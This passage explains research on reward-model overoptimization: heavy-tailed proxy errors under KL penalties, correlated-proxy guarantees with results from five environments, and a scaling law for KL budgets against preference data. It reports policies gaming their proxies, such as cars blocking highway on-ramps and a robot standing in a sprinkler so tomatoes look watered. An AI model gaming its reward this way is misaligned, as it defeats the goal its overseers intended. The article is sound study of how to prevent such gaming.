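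|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain 10 points falls toward zero as the outputs become more extreme, whereas the light tail requires at least about 7.6 nats. If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference. Under a heavy-tailed proxy error, the policy's proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while its true value does not improve.

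The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but it can create a new error when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

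The KL penalty works when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The optimal policy then raises the average of each by 1/β. Half of every gain in the proxy is therefore an increase in the true value, which keeps rising as the penalty is weakened.

The tail of the error distribution also matters for other kinds of optimization. Kwa and colleagues show that when one keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, and the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, continually raising the threshold brings the average true value back to that of the reference. Shrinking q in a quantilizer has the same effect, so nearly all the improvement disappears, although the quantilizer's cap still limits the harm.

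The researchers tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal for OpenAssistant on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

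In a direct search for token sequences with high Starling scores, the best one found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same KL divergence would be enough to keep only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary outputs, which would raise the average reward far more.

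This is reasonable evidence that these two models do not have the kind of heavy tail the theorem requires. But the tests cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, and both models are small by current standards. The tests also measure the tail of the reward, and the researchers infer the tail of the error from that.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that stronger optimization keeps raising the true value if the errors depend on that value. Suppose the true value V is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1, where the errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from outputs in this range, so extreme selection leaves the true value at about 1 instead of raising it further. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why overoptimization is common even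 though reward models seem light-tailed.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace assumptions about tails with a correlation that one can estimate. They study an agent whose actions move it between states of its environment. They call a proxy reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

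A short calculation leads to their guarantee. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals

r·(true reward) + √(1 − r²)·(remainder)

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can change the average remainder by at most √χ², where χ² measures its divergence from the base policy over visited states and actions. Rearranging gives

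true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]/r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. At χ² = 100, the proxy would have to gain more than 6 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The divergence has to be measured over visited states because small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can provide a similar guarantee. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

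They compared penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked highway on-ramps.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- In chat, a small reward model served as the proxy for a larger one.
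- In a simple grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
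|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures. Outside chat and the grid world, what the penalty measured generally mattered more than the choice of divergence. In glucose control, including states in the penalty improved the result by about 25, while switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. Chi-squared did slightly better in chat, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

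However, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action penalty. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best median of any penalty, −10.24, but training on the true reward reached −2.65. A penalty can keep a policy from exploiting a proxy, but it doesn't make the proxy a better measure of the true reward.

The comparison also uses the penalty strength that gives each method the highest true reward. Users who rely on a proxy can't choose the strength this way because they don't know the true reward, so in practice the range of strengths that work matters as much as the best result. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties and penalties on visited states tended to work over a wider range.

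Visited-state penalties depend on a density ratio that a classifier estimates. They are therefore least reliable when the two policies visit few of the same states, which is when the penalty matters most. A test of this method should check the classifier as well as the policy.

### How the KL budget should grow with data

An important practical question in training with a learned reward model is how much KL divergence the preference data can support. The usual starting point is a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

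In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues added the missing variable. Let K be the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K reflects how far any policy can shift the mean of a normal distribution at a given KL divergence. The part with M comes from the number of relevant responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so we can use them at best to identify the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal values grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

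More data therefore raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, made from 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

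A curve of the form a + b·√(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak when the labels were accurate, and about 95 to 96 percent when noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, curves in log M, √M and M explained 99, 80 and 57 percent. The data clearly rule out fast growth with M. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, although √(log M) fits better for the larger ones with accurate labels. Replacing best-of-n with tilting gave almost the same results.

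They advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget gives up optimization that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. With ten times as much data, the upper limit allows about 2.3 more nats, or ten times as many candidates in best-of-n. The constructed method guarantees the benefit of only half that increase, so a cautious user might add 1.2 nats, which means using about three times as many candidates, and test again.

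The new law explains the early square-root growth in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves but not their later decline. Its formula gives the best achievable gain, so it levels off once K exceeds the limit set by the data. A policy that keeps maximizing a flawed proxy can get worse, and the formula does not predict how quickly. The formula also assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold rewards in the experiments were somewhat skewed. Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats, so the experiments did not use it to test larger budgets.
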